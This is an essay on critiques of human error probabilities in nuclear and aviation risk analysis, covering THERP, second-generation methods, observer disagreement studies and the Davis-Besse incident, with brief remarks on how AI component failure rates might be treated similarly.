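# Critiques of Human Error Probabilities and Their Bearing on AI Failure Rates

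## How human error came to be given a probability

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a risk assessment that identifies how people might fail at the tasks a system depends on and estimates how likely those failures are. Its main product is the human error probability (HEP), the estimated probability that a person or crew fails at a specified task. American engineers and psychologists developed HRA for nuclear weapons assembly and then for nuclear power plants. Analysts in the oil industry, air traffic control and chemical processing later adopted it. Nuclear regulators still use it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is on the sixth issue of its assessment guide, *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), and plans the next major review for December 2027.

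Researchers have argued for about forty years over whether a human error probability describes anything real. The best-known critics are Erik Hollnagel, who works on cognitive systems engineering; Ed Dougherty, a nuclear risk analyst; and Sidney Dekker, an aviation safety researcher.

### Why reactor studies needed the numbers

In the mid-1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission judged a reactor design by whether it could survive a fixed set of "credible" accidents, each combined with the worst single failure of an active component. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) lists the doubts that arose about this approach. Some combinations of several failures might be more likely than the single-failure cases, and as utilities built more reactors, unlikely accidents could add up to a significant public risk. In response, the Commission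 ordered the Reactor Safety Study, which appeared in 1975 and was the first large-scale probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A PRA combines the probabilities of component failures and human failures into the probability of an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the Commission as regulator, expresses the underlying idea of risk as three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

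The main part of such a model is the event tree, which starts from an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety function that has to work afterwards. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) explains that every branching point has two outcomes, success and failure. Engineers can usually calculate the failure probability of a pump or a relay from engineering knowledge, but some branching points depend on what people do. After a loss of coolant, for instance, the operators may have to switch the emergency cooling to recirculation because the first supply of water is finite. Analysts need a probability for that action too, because they calculate the probability of a path by multiplying the probabilities along it.

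The study's analysts therefore needed probabilities for human actions, but they found neither suitable methods nor experts willing to answer their questions, according to Forester and colleagues. They still supplied figures for a few cases, always for the probability that the operators "fail to" do something. The figures came from an early version of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories had first presented in 1962. Swain and his colleagues had spent the 1960s collecting performance data, mainly to support the reliability of weapons assembly. The version in the reactor study covered simple lapses such as missing a step in a procedure, reading the wrong indicator or selecting the wrong switch.

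*Human Reliability Analysis* (French, Bedford and colleagues, 2011) describes the operator in this arrangement as "another component in the system". The field's own standard handbook uses the same description, in a section headed "The Human as a System Component". The analyst lists the tasks a person must carry out correctly after the initiating event and gives each one a probability of failure. When a safety function in the model fails because of something people did or did not do, analysts call this a human failure event. In the early years, accident analysts often handed a list of human events to an HRA specialist, who assigned the probabilities, often in isolation from the rest of the team. Forester and colleagues no longer regard this as good practice.

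In 1978, a commission under Harold Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study and complained of insufficient data and uncertainty about how people actually behave during accidents. Six months later, in March 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania occurred. The crew misunderstood the state of the plant and shut off the injection of water into the reactor cooling system. Asking whether operators "fail to" perform a required action does not easily capture this error, because the crew's deliberate action made matters worse. HRA analysts now call such an act an error of commission, as opposed to an error of omission. The accident also increased the demand for human error probabilities. Utilities improved their hardware in response, so human actions made up more of the remaining risk, and regulators wanted those actions modeled better.

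### How the calculation works

In its simplest form a human error probability is a frequency:

HEP = number of failures ÷ number of opportunities to fail

If technicians left a type of valve in the wrong position 3 times in 1,000 maintenance jobs, the human error probability (HEP) for that task would be 0.003. Calculating it this way requires that an observer can recognise a failure, that someone has counted the opportunities for error, and that the 1,000 jobs were similar enough to pool.

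Serious accidents are rare, so for most emergency tasks the record needed for this division does not exist. Analysts start instead from a nominal rate, a failure probability that they assign to a type of task before considering the circumstances. Boring puts typical nominal values for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The analyst then adjusts for performance-shaping factors, meaning conditions such as time pressure, fatigue or unclear procedures that make performance worse or better than the baseline. Many methods make the adjustment by multiplying:

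HEP = nominal rate × factor 1 × factor 2 × … × factor k

A multiplier of 1 leaves the rate unchanged, a larger one raises it, and a smaller one lowers it. In an invented example, a task has a nominal rate of 0.001. The crew is short of time, which carries a multiplier of 10, and the written procedure is poor, which carries a multiplier of 5. The resulting rate is 0.001 × 10 × 5 = 0.05, or one failure in twenty attempts.

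The result then goes into the event tree. Suppose that the initiating event happens once in 1,000 years and that only the crew's action can prevent it from damaging the reactor. With the nominal rate, the model predicts damage once in a million years. With the adjusted rate, it predicts damage once in 20,000 years, a fiftyfold increase that comes entirely from two judgements about working conditions.

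The formula can give results above 1, which cannot be probabilities. With a nominal rate of 0.01 and a third adverse factor of 5, the same arithmetic gives 2.5, so a method of this kind needs a ceiling or a correction. There is also no agreed list of factors. Boring reports that methods use from one to fifty factors, and that the NRC's guidance on good practice suggests considering at least fifteen.

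Multiplying error probabilities across several human tasks is also difficult to justify, because people's failures are seldom independent. French and colleagues imagine seven safety barriers, each of which fails one time in ten. If the barriers are independent, all seven fail together once in ten million times. At Chernobyl, they argue, the pressure to finish an engineering experiment within a fixed time led the operators to compromise several barriers at once. The early methods gave this problem some attention. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, devote a full chapter to dependence between tasks, with five levels from none to complete. But an analyst still has to choose the level, and that choice can affect the result more than the nominal error rates do.

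Swain and Guttmann were also fairly modest about the probabilities in their handbook, which they offered as adequate for comparing equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". These comparisons can be sound even when the absolute values contain a good deal of error, provided the error runs in the same direction on both sides. A licensing decision that depends on whether a plant meets a numerical safety target requires much more accurate absolute values.

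### From the 1983 handbook to the "new view"

Swain and Guttmann published the final version of the handbook in 1983, and it remains the reference point for methods that adjust nominal error rates for tasks, now called first-generation HRA. In the same year, a NATO conference on human error met in Bellagio, Italy. Its organisers, Moray and Senders, later published a book on the subject, *Human error cause, prediction, and reduction* (1991). Two of the conference's position papers opposed the whole approach. According to *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), David Woods urged researchers to look behind the error at the designs that induce it, while Hollnagel questioned whether human error exists as a phenomenon at all. Hollnagel wanted research on how people decide and act, including ordinary variation in their performance. These views gained support in the 1990s but stayed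 well outside the mainstream.

HRA practitioners also pressed for change. In a 1990 editorial in *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*, "Human reliability analysis – where shouldst thou turn?", Dougherty called for a second generation of methods. In *Context and human reliability analysis*, Dougherty (1993) described that plea as "all but unheard" and set out what he thought was wrong with existing methods. Methods like THERP assume that the reliability of an action follows from the reliability of its steps, yet they have no rule for when to stop dividing a task into smaller steps. The main rival approach took the probability of failure from a curve plotted against the time available, and in its pure form involved hardly any analysis of the task. Dougherty still wanted to reform HRA rather than abandon it, and he accepted Swain's view that in a plant run by written procedures, the search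 for likely errors has to begin with the procedures.

The methods he had asked for came at the end of the decade. Hollnagel published the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) in 1998, and in 2000 the NRC issued a revised version of A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), which analysts use to look for situations in which an unsafe action becomes likely. Both methods start from the context in which someone acts, which consists of the state of the system, the task, the information, the goals and the working conditions. Moura, Beer and colleagues describe the change as a move away from the characteristics of the task and from a "hypothetical inherent human error probability".

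Boring found that writers separate the generations by different criteria: whether a method models cognition, whether it models context, whether it covers errors of commission, or simply how old it is. He found that a method such as SPAR-H, a simplified descendant of THERP from 2005, falls into different generations depending on the criterion. He also points out that the 1983 handbook discusses cognition, context and errors of commission. The label "second generation" is therefore best read as describing where the analysis starts.

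Most second-generation methods still produce a number. CREAM has tables of failure estimates, and ATHEANA relies on expert judgement. Bley (2002), in *New methods for human reliability analysis*, thought that the results of existing analyses looked decidedly different from real accidents, and took this as a reason to search for challenging contexts and find new ways of quantifying them. Seven years later Forester and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop ATHEANA, argued that analysts can predict unsafe actions and their likelihoods in the sense that one can give the odds of a coin toss without knowing how the next toss will land. The comparison is somewhat generous to HRA, because anyone can check a coin's odds by tossing it a thousand times, while Forester and colleagues concede that the field has too little relevant experience to calibrate its estimates. They also explain that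 the newer methods rely so heavily on judgement because the contexts involved are too complicated to reduce to simple tables. These methods therefore describe the situation more fully, but their estimates are harder to check.

Dekker's "new view" is a different kind of proposal. Dekker, Siegenthaler and Laursen (2007) treat "human error" as the starting point of an investigation and as a consequence of deeper trouble in the organisation. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Woods and James Reason. The investigator tries to find out why an action made sense to the people who took it, since it may make sense to others in the same position. Despite their disputes, HRA and the new view overlap here. Boring, writing from within HRA, also regards error as the result of situational pressures rather than individual shortcomings. The two approaches differ in what they try to produce.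 An ATHEANA analyst studying Three Mile Island would want to know how likely a crew is to stop the water injection in those conditions, and how likely the conditions are. An investigator following Dekker would want to know what the instruments and the training had led that crew to believe. The result is an explanation that someone can use to change the plant or the training, and it often contains no probability.

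### Three separate objections

Writers on both sides tend to treat the criticisms of HRA as one, but there are at least three, and each concerns a different part of the arithmetic.

One objection is that errors are not countable events, so there would be no number of failures to divide by the number of opportunities. Swain's own definition, as quoted in Kirwan's *A Guide to Practical Human Reliability Assessment* (1994), makes an error any action that "exceeds some limit of acceptability", so somebody has to set the limit, and may do so only after the outcome is known. Dougherty describes an emergency at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, in which the operators departed from the written procedure to pursue another plan, which worked. The regulator shut the plant for 14 months over the violation, while the utility rewrote the procedure to match what the operators had done. Dougherty classes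 their action as an unsafe act, but also as the best action open to them. It is hard to say whether a database should count it as an error. Hollnagel and René Amalberti later used the general point to argue against the category of "human error" itself.

Even a critic who agrees on what counts as a failure can deny that there is a base rate. On this view, a task has no failure probability apart from the circumstances in which people perform it, so the 0.001 in the worked example refers to nothing. Hollnagel (2005), in *Human Reliability Assessment in Context*, argues that failures are a function of the context, and that analysts should look for the variability of the context "rather than the 'human error probability'". If that is correct, it is a mistake to start with a nominal rate and adjust it for conditions, because the conditions explain the failures.

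The remaining objection is that multiplying by a list of factors hides how failures come about. Time pressure may do little harm to a crew with a clear procedure and a great deal to a crew that has to work out what is happening. Separately chosen multipliers, such as 10 for time pressure and 5 for the lack of a clear procedure, will miss this interaction. Ekanem's *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)* (2013) lists the lack of an explicit causal model and the inability to represent how failures and influencing factors depend on one another among the main unsolved problems of HRA.

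One can accept any of these objections without accepting the others. ATHEANA's developers agree that context drives failure but still assign probabilities to unsafe actions. Ekanem's complaint about missing causes led to another HRA method, but a better method would not answer the objection that errors cannot be counted.

French and colleagues remark that assessments of software reliability had largely adopted a similar approach to the errors of programmers. Risk analysts may want to do the same for AI components, meaning trained models, or agents built on them, that serve as parts of a larger system. Developers report how often these components fail in a set of trials, and an analyst could enter that figure in a risk model as a nominal rate. Their failure rate may also depend on their inputs, their instructions and the tools around them. If so, the analyst has to decide what the figure measures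 and whether it holds outside the trials.

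## Whether an error is an event that can be counted

A human error probability divides failures by opportunities, so the number of failures must not depend on who counts them. In *The Emperor's New Clothes* (2001), Erik Hollnagel and René Amalberti, a physician who specialises in aviation safety, argued that "human error" cannot provide such a number. They objected that the term is ambiguous, that investigators infer causes backwards from outcomes, and that the search for causes has no natural stopping point. They also reported a small study in which observers of the same work disagreed about nearly every error.

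### The word and the search for causes

"Error" can mean a cause, an action or an outcome. The June 1985 emergency at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant included all three. The plant had lost the main water supply to its two steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. An operator trying to start the backup supply by hand pressed the wrong pair of buttons. The control system reacted as if both steam generators had a broken steam line, and closed off the backup water to both. Someone who uses "error" for a cause will count one, the operator error that cut off the backup water. Someone who counts wrong actions could count two, one for each button. Someone who counts outcomes could also count two, one for each isolated steam generator, or just one, the loss of backup cooling. All of these descriptions are accurate, but they become a problem when a database collects them from different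 reporters and adds them up.

Investigators usually start from a bad outcome and work back until they reach an action that, if done differently, would have prevented it. An observer in a control room could have seen an operator press two buttons, but investigators have to infer the inattention or confusion they later name as the reason.

People rarely start looking for an error unless something has gone wrong, and this affects what gets counted. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) argue in *Behind Human Error* that the quality of a decision is only loosely connected to the quality of its outcome, and that people who know the outcome judge the decision differently. They conclude that attributing error is "fundamentally a social and psychological process". Some definitions require hindsight. Dougherty defines an error of commission as an action with an effect that the person did not intend,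 or one that is "inappropriate considering the situation in hindsight". An analyst can check the first condition by asking the person what they intended, but can apply the second only after the event is over.

An error rate can depend heavily on how a reviewer defines an error. Suppose that 100 crews postpone the same step in a procedure by five minutes, and the delay does harm in 3 cases. A reviewer who judges by results will record 3 errors in 100 opportunities, while one who judges by the written procedure will record 100.

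Investigators can also keep looking for causes for as long as they choose. *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event*, published by the plant's operating utility, Toledo Edison, reports that the operator pressed the wrong buttons, then lists design deficiencies, equipment failures and human factors problems that made the consequences worse. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigation, *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), traces the causes further. The buttons were knee-high on a panel behind the main console, in five similar pairs, with labels that did not make their function clear. The operator had never used them before, and his training simulator did not include them. In January 1985 the utility had told the NRC that these buttons were among the main items needing improvement, but it did not expect to finish the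 redesign until late 1986.

An investigator could therefore stop at the operator, the panel, the training, the utility's schedule or the regulator who had received the letter. Woods and colleagues open their book with a parable about this. An operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. Some "enlightened people" blame the managers and designers instead. The managers and designers reply that they had deadlines and budgets and could not have known the consequences, and the enlightened people do not know how to answer.

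A count of causes depends heavily on such choices. Davis-Besse counts as one operator error if the investigator stops early, and perhaps as none if the investigator goes on to consider the panel. A count of actions depends on them much less, because the operator pressed the wrong pair of buttons wherever the explanation ends, and he recognised this himself when he went back to the panel. The stopping point is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain accidents or assign responsibility, but it does not show that wrong actions cannot be counted. Hollnagel and Amalberti need their evidence about observers to show that.

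### Three hours of air traffic control

The study tested an instrument for recording errors in live air traffic control. Observers had to count errors and sort them into the categories of the developers' taxonomy. A controller and a psychologist together watched three working controllers for 60 minutes each. A debriefing afterwards cleared up some of the supposed errors.

| | First session | Second session | Third session |
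|---|---|---|---|
| Actions recorded | 50 | 35 | 33 |
| Errors according to the observing controller | 30 | 16 | 8 |
| Errors according to the psychologist | 11 | 9 | 12 |
| Errors on which both agreed | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| "Errors" clarified in debriefing | 12 | 6 | 2 |

Across the three sessions, at least one observer marked 79 actions as errors, and both observers marked 7 of them. Two people marking the same numbers of actions at random would have agreed on about 14 (7 in the first session, 4 in the second and 3 in the third). The observers seem to have been attending to different things, because most of the shorter list would have fallen inside the longer one if one observer had only been stricter, and it did not. According to Dekker's *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* (2007), the controllers explained errors by working conditions such as the interface, the staffing and the time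 available, while the psychologists looked for lapses of attention and failures of working memory.

The two observers would also have ranked the three controllers they watched in opposite orders of reliability. The observing controller called 60 percent of the recorded actions errors in the first session, 46 percent in the second and 24 percent in the third, while the psychologist called 22, 26 and 36 percent errors. Swain and Guttmann recommended their probabilities for comparisons, but comparisons are sound only if the measurement error runs in the same direction throughout, and in these sessions it did not.

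The debriefings resolved 20 of the disputed actions, many of which turned out to be normal. According to Dekker, these "errors" were deliberate strategies for dealing with problems or situations that the controllers had foreseen and the observers had not. In a hypothetical case, a controller keeps an aircraft low for longer than usual so that it stays below traffic that will arrive in a few minutes, and an observer thinks the controller has forgotten to let it climb.

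The study covered only three controllers and three hours, which is too little data to estimate a general rate of disagreement between observers. It also cannot separate the effect of a profession from the effect of a person, because each session had only one observer of each kind. That would take at least two controllers and two psychologists watching the same work. Better training or a clearer taxonomy might have improved the result. People also have an interest in describing their own odd-looking actions as deliberate, which weakens the debriefings as evidence.

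The study does establish that observers can use a purpose-built instrument on ordinary work and produce two almost unrelated lists. Anyone who proposes to turn such lists into a rate should first show that their own observers agree. However, the finding does not apply well to failures that have a physical criterion. If the observers had been counting the times two aircraft came closer than the permitted distance, radar records could have settled most of their disagreements.

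### Doctors and gun owners

Dekker's own contribution begins by comparing the accidental deaths caused by doctors and gun owners. The United States has about 700,000 physicians, and the Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year. That is between 0.063 and 0.14 accidental deaths per physician per year, or as many as one for every seven doctors. The country's 80 million gun owners cause about 1,500 accidental deaths a year, or 0.000019 each. By this calculation, doctors are up to 7,500 times as likely as gun owners to kill someone through human error.

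Dekker calls the comparison ridiculous but doesn't explain why. Its plainest fault is that it divides by the number of physicians and gun owners instead of by their opportunities to fail. A physician may make thousands of decisions a year about patients who are already ill, while a gun owner may not touch the gun all year. If each physician made a hypothetical 2,000 treatment decisions a year, the upper estimate would be one death in about 14,000 decisions. Calculating a comparable rate for guns would require a count of how often their owners handle them.

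The numerator is also uncertain. Dekker's ratio uses the upper estimate of deaths, and the lower one would give about 3,300 instead of 7,500. In 2016 Martin Makary and Michael Daniel put the number of deaths at more than 251,000. Respectful Insolence's *Do medical errors really kill a quarter of a million people* (2016), a critical blog post, compares this with about 715,000 deaths a year in American hospitals, which would mean that medical error causes some 35 percent of them. With Dekker's number of physicians, more than one doctor in three would kill a patient each year. Such a wide spread is unsurprising, because a reviewer has to decide whether better care would have saved someone who was already seriously ill.

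Better data could fix faults of this kind. A hospital can define a wrong dose, count the injections and report the fraction that were wrong. Dekker's other objections are meant to hold however good the data are.

One objection to counting errors is that the categories are circular. Robert Helmreich, who developed methods for observing airline crews, wrote that errors result from fatigue, workload and fear, and also from poor communication and "flawed decision making". Dekker asks whether a flawed decision isn't itself an error. If it is, the theory explains errors by other errors, and an analyst cannot tell which of the two to count. Dekker repeats the point in a dialogue between characters borrowed from Galileo, one of whom protests that replacing "error" with "poor decision" relabels the error without explaining it.

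The categories also overlap. Observers using Helmreich's method have to separate "procedure errors", made while carrying out a prescribed sequence, from "proficiency errors", which come from a lack of skill or practice. A pilot who enters the wrong altitude in the flight computer could belong under either heading. This overlap is a good reason to distrust a table that compares the two kinds of error, but a weaker reason to distrust the total, because the altitude was wrong under either heading and anyone can check it against the one air traffic control had assigned.

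Dekker is least persuasive on the finding, from the same cockpit observations, that crews missed more than half of the errors the observers recorded. Dekker calls it "hubris" to claim that this proves the observers' method superior, because the claim ignores what the actions meant to the people who performed them. This objection applies to a deliberate shortcut that an outsider has misread, but not to an altitude that the crew entered wrongly and failed to notice, which is the kind of event a safety analyst would most want to know about.

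Dekker then goes well beyond such cases and claims that an error becomes real only because a community of specialists has developed tools that make it visible and has agreed on a language for it. Researchers who study how experts make decisions in their normal surroundings would watch the same cockpit and see a continuous flow of assessments and adjustments, with no separate "procedure error". Dekker argues that no bare facts could decide between the two descriptions, because observers always bring a theory with them. In their 2003 guide to maintenance errors, James Reason and Alan Hobbs mentioned psychologists who deny that errors exist and declined to pursue "that doubtful line of argument". Dekker quotes this as an example of how supporters of a ruling theory protect it.

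The argument does not support so strong a conclusion. Members of a category that people have constructed can still be countable. Goals in football exist only because players and officials have agreed on rules, yet spectators have no difficulty counting them. Goals differ from the "errors" in the air traffic study because the rules for goals exist before the match and leave little to the observer. The debriefings also pose a problem for Dekker. After the controllers explained what they had foreseen, many of the "errors" became normal actions. If errors are only what a method makes visible, it is hard to see why this new information should have changed anything. Dekker answers that siding with the practitioner misses the point, since no observer's description corresponds to a reality independent of observers.

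That answer also applies to Dekker's own proposals. He suggests that organisations look for signs such as "distancing through differencing", in which people dismiss an accident elsewhere because that site seems different from theirs. He concedes that it is debatable whether such processes are "any more real" than the errors they would replace. An argument that counts equally against every measure of safety gives no particular reason to give up human error probabilities.

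Dekker's more modest objection, which does not depend on any of this, is that error counting assumes without support that more errors mean less safety. An organisation whose staff often depart from procedures may be adapting well to conditions that the procedures were not written for. The objection applies to a manager who uses the number of deviations as a safety score, but not to a risk analyst who wants to know how often crews fail to cool a reactor, because the analyst does not need the assumption.

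### Counting failed functions

Defenders of risk assessment can therefore reply that they count human failure events rather than errors. A human failure event is the failure of a function in the risk model, regardless of what anyone was thinking. Analysts count a pump failure when the pump does not deliver enough water in time, and they can count a crew's failures in the same way.

Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth (2022), in *The Human Failure event*, trace the term "human failure event" to the work that led to ATHEANA in the mid-1990s. ATHEANA's developers saw that "human error" meant different things to different people and had no direct connection to the systems that engineers were modeling. THERP had defined error as an "out-of-tolerance action", which is a failure in a task. The new term moved attention to the consequence for the plant. For example, if an operator misunderstands what is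 happening, the human failure event is the wrong diagnosis that results.

This answers much of the criticism. The analyst chooses one of the three meanings of "error", the outcome, and describes it before anything has happened, which reduces the influence of hindsight. Counting errors does not require identifying their causes, so it does not matter where a search for causes would stop. Plant records can often show whether the function failed, without a psychologist observing the operators.

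Paglioni and colleagues support this approach but say the field has carried it out poorly. They report that HRA has never had an agreed definition of the human failure event or of how much work it should cover. ATHEANA leaves the matter to the analyst. SPAR-H lets analysts divide the event into tasks, so in practice it can be the failure of a single task. IDHEAS, a more recent NRC method, treats the event both as something larger than a task and as the result of failing one "critical" task. Under that rule, an operator who misreads an instrument may produce a human failure event even if the crew's diagnosis turns out to be right. Paglioni and colleagues also call it nonsensical that some documents refer to crews "performing" a human failure event, or to the event's success.

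They propose to define it as the failed state of an overarching objective, such as diagnosing the situation, which is a sensible level for a risk model. But their full definition adds that an "erroneous, unintentional action" initiates the event. This brings back the concept the new term was supposed to avoid, since someone again has to decide whether the action was erroneous. It also fits badly with Three Mile Island, where the crew shut off the cooling water on purpose. A risk model has to include that action whatever the crew intended, so the definition would be more useful without the addition.

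Analysts who agree on what the event is can still disagree about its probability. In a series of studies that compared thirteen HRA methods, the organisers gave every team the same predefined human failure events. The estimates still differed considerably between methods, and between teams using the same method. This shows that the probability of a rare event is difficult to estimate, but it does not imply that the event cannot be counted.

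### Two minutes and 39 seconds at Davis-Besse

The rest of the Davis-Besse incident is a hard test for the reply, because people who knew the facts well classified the same decision in incompatible ways.

One of the two main feedwater pumps stopped at 1:35 a.m., and the reactor shut down automatically half a minute later. Valves then closed without cause and cut off steam to the other pump, so the main water supply stopped at about 1:40. A minute later, an operator pressed the wrong buttons. The shift supervisor corrected the mistake within about a minute, and it would have had no significant effect if the equipment had worked. But the valves that should have reopened stayed shut, and both backup pumps had tripped because they were turning too fast. Operators ran down to the locked pump rooms to restart the pumps by hand.

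If both steam generators were "dry" and no water was reaching them, the emergency procedure required the crew to cool the reactor directly. In this method, which operators call "feed and bleed", the crew pumps water in and lets hot coolant escape through valves into the containment building. It would probably have worked, but it would have contaminated the building and closed the plant for days of cleaning. The supervisor held off while the assistant supervisor went to start a small electric pump that had been out of use since January. Starting it meant opening four valves and fitting fuses, in four separate places. The assistant supervisor did this in about four minutes, although other operators had needed 15 to 20 minutes to walk through the job.

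By the NRC's timeline, both steam generators met the written criterion for "dry" at 1:48:51, and water from the small pump reached one of them at 1:51:30. The crew was out of compliance with the procedure for 2 minutes and 39 seconds.

Dougherty considered this a successful violation and "clearly not" an error, and the utility later rewrote the procedure to match. Investigators from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed it as one of four operator errors in the incident. They also found that the crew probably did not know they had reached the point where the rule applied. A steam generator counted as dry if its pressure was below a set value and falling, or if its water level was under 8 inches. The level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, which made 8 inches very hard to read. No recorder in the control room showed the trend in pressure, and both channels of the computer display designed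 to provide this information were out of service.

The supervisor gave yet another account. He told the investigators that feed and bleed was a drastic step and that "I didn't want to do it prematurely". He meant to wait until the procedure required it, so on his account he was trying to follow the rule. According to the investigators, his reluctance to contaminate the building also influenced him. A colleague in the control room and the operations superintendent, by telephone, had both raised the option with him. The evidence does not support a charge of simple defiance, and Dougherty allows that the violation was "maybe not quite deliberately" made. The delay alone also cannot easily explain the plant's subsequent 14-month shutdown, which Dougherty at one point attributes to the violation. The investigators counted eleven equipment malfunctions besides the wrong buttons, and considered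 the multiple equipment failures the main reason the event mattered for safety.

The same 2 minutes and 39 seconds can thus count as an error, a justified violation, an attempt at compliance, or good practice that the procedure did not yet include. Hindsight affects the favourable verdicts as much as the critical one. Dougherty judged the plan the best available partly because it worked, and it worked so quickly because the assistant supervisor did a 15-minute job in four minutes.

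The definition of a human failure event uses none of these labels. Suppose an analyst had written in 1984 that the crew fails if it does not restore some means of cooling the core within 30 minutes of losing all feedwater. Engineers can defend such a limit from physics. A draft analysis by the plant's manufacturer found that the core would start to lose its water cover after about 37 minutes if nobody did anything, and that suitable action at 30 minutes would prevent this. The crew had water flowing again in about 12 minutes, so by this definition it did not fail, and the NRC, Dougherty and the supervisor would all have to agree.

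Other definitions of failure give different answers. If failure means not starting feed and bleed once both steam generators are dry, then this crew failed. Another reliability analysis, prepared for the utility in 1981, required full flow from one backup pump within 10 minutes of losing the main supply, and the crew took about 13. The analysis also accepted an alternative within 30 minutes, but it involved opening a relief valve by hand, which the crew did not do. All these criteria existed or could have existed before the incident, and each can be checked against the plant's records, but they produce different counts.

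### What is left of the objection

If a function's physical criterion and time limit are stated in advance, people with opposite views of the crew will get the same number of failures from the same records. This answers the strongest version of the objection, that human failures cannot be counted or that every count merely reflects the observer. Dekker's argument about social construction does not prevent such counts, just as it does not prevent engineers from counting failed pumps.

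Analysts must still choose a criterion, and their choice can change the answer. A pump's failure rate also depends on how much water the analyst requires and how soon, and engineers deal with this by stating the requirement next to the rate. Human reliability analysts can do the same, provided they choose the function that bears on the accident rather than a procedural step that is easier to check. At Davis-Besse, the procedure was an unreliable guide to what was safe, and the utility later changed it. A clear criterion can still be the wrong one, as when an AI benchmark's automatic grader rejects a correct answer.

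Most of Hollnagel and Amalberti's evidence still applies at the level of tasks. This is a serious problem for HRA because crews lose a whole safety function too rarely for analysts to get its failure rate by counting. Analysts instead build that rate up from rates for smaller actions, such as reading an indicator or selecting a switch, which are based on counts of out-of-tolerance actions. Someone had to decide what the tolerance was and whether each action fell outside it. This is usually easy for a switch, because there is a right one to select. It can be as hard as it was in the air traffic study when the action is diagnosis, planning or a decision to wait, and these actions mattered most at Three Mile Island and in the 2 minutes and 39 seconds at Davis-Besse.

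Simulators offer a partial solution. The NRC and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute both keep databases of how operators perform in simulated emergencies, broken down into functions, tasks or subtasks. Exercise designers can fix the correct response beforehand and count every crew that faced the situation, including those for whom nothing went wrong. They can also give two observers the same recording and publish how often the observers agree. A count made this way would meet the objection that errors are not countable. But it would still combine crews with good gauges and crews with gauges like those at Davis-Besse, and Hollnagel's claim that failures are a function of the context is an objection to combining them.

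## Whether there is a base rate for context to modify

Hollnagel's objection to combining data from crews that worked in different conditions is sound if a nominal rate means a tendency to fail that belongs to the person or the task alone. The objection fails if the rate means the probability of failure in a stated context, or the average of such probabilities over the contexts that occur.

### Hollnagel's argument

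Hollnagel's reasoning in the 2005 article runs roughly as follows:

1. Risk analysts modeled HRA on PRA, which divides a system into parts and gives each part its own failure probability.
2. This makes sense only if analysts can study the parts separately.
3. Human functions do not divide into parts in the way that technical functions do.
4. Accident studies show that failures of action are a function of the context.
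5. Analysts should therefore look for the variability of the context instead of a human error probability.

Hollnagel expected this conclusion to change PRA as well, and not only the human part of it.

Some good evidence supports the claim about dividing human functions. An engineer can test a relay on a bench and expect roughly the same result once it is installed. THERP treats the steps of a procedure in much the same way. After an operator finishes a task, an observer can describe it as a sequence of actions, with action 202 before action 203, but Dougherty doubted that this sequence has anything to do with how reliably people perform the task. One of his examples is the switch to recirculation after a loss of coolant. A method that plots failure against time needs a starting point for this step. Starting at the alarm that calls for the switch is wrong because the operators have trained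 for the moment when the first supply of water runs low, so they are already expecting the alarm. Starting when the pipe breaks is just as wrong. The step has no clear beginning, and its chance of success depends on what the crew was thinking about beforehand.

Hollnagel (2017), in *Understanding how things happen*, goes further and rejects several assumptions behind risk models: that a system consists of meaningful parts, that each part either works or fails, that analysts can describe each part's failure probability individually, and that events follow a fixed order. He thinks risks emerge from the everyday adjustments people make to get their work done. He had already applied this criticism to his own method, *CREAM*. In a 2012 disclaimer on his web page about it, he calls the method obsolete, partly because it looks at only one "component" of the system, the human, and partly because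 it studies how actions fail instead of how performance varies.

Some of these objections are too strong when applied to risk models. A crew's performance may vary continuously, but a human failure event still either happens or does not, which is all a risk model needs. Whether human work divides into parts also seems to depend on the work. Selecting a labeled switch is a fairly separate act, but deciding whether to wait for a colleague who is trying to start a pump depends on everything else that is going on.

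Hollnagel's article cites Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), which describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant's path is irregular, but Simon argued that most of the complexity is in the beach. The ant is fairly simple and turns aside at each obstacle. Simon suggested that the same holds for people. In a control room, a strange series of actions may be a series of ordinary responses to strange indications. At Three Mile Island, for example, the crew cut back the cooling water because the level indicator they relied on read high and their training had warned them against overfilling the system.

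Simon is awkward to cite against dividing a task into parts, however, because an essay in the same book argues that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable". The interactions within each part are strong and those between parts are weak, so a scientist can learn a good deal by studying the parts one at a time. A risk analyst could accept everything Simon wrote about the ant and still break a procedure into steps, as an approximation whose error somebody would have to check.

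### What a nominal rate might be

A nominal rate could be any of at least three different quantities:

- An average rate is the share of failures over all the occasions on which people perform the task, in whatever conditions they happen to meet. The 3 misplaced valves in 1,000 maintenance jobs would give a rate of this kind.
- A conditional rate at a reference context is the probability of failure under conditions that the analyst has chosen as a standard, such as working instruments, a clear procedure and enough time.
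- An intrinsic tendency is a disposition to fail that the person brings to the task, or that the task has in itself, before any conditions act on it.

Methods do not always specify whether a base rate is an intrinsic tendency to fail, an average, or the rate under standard conditions. Some are based on the principle that every task has a basic probability of failure, which conditions then affect. That probability sounds like an intrinsic tendency, although the numbers in the tables may well come from averages or from standard conditions.

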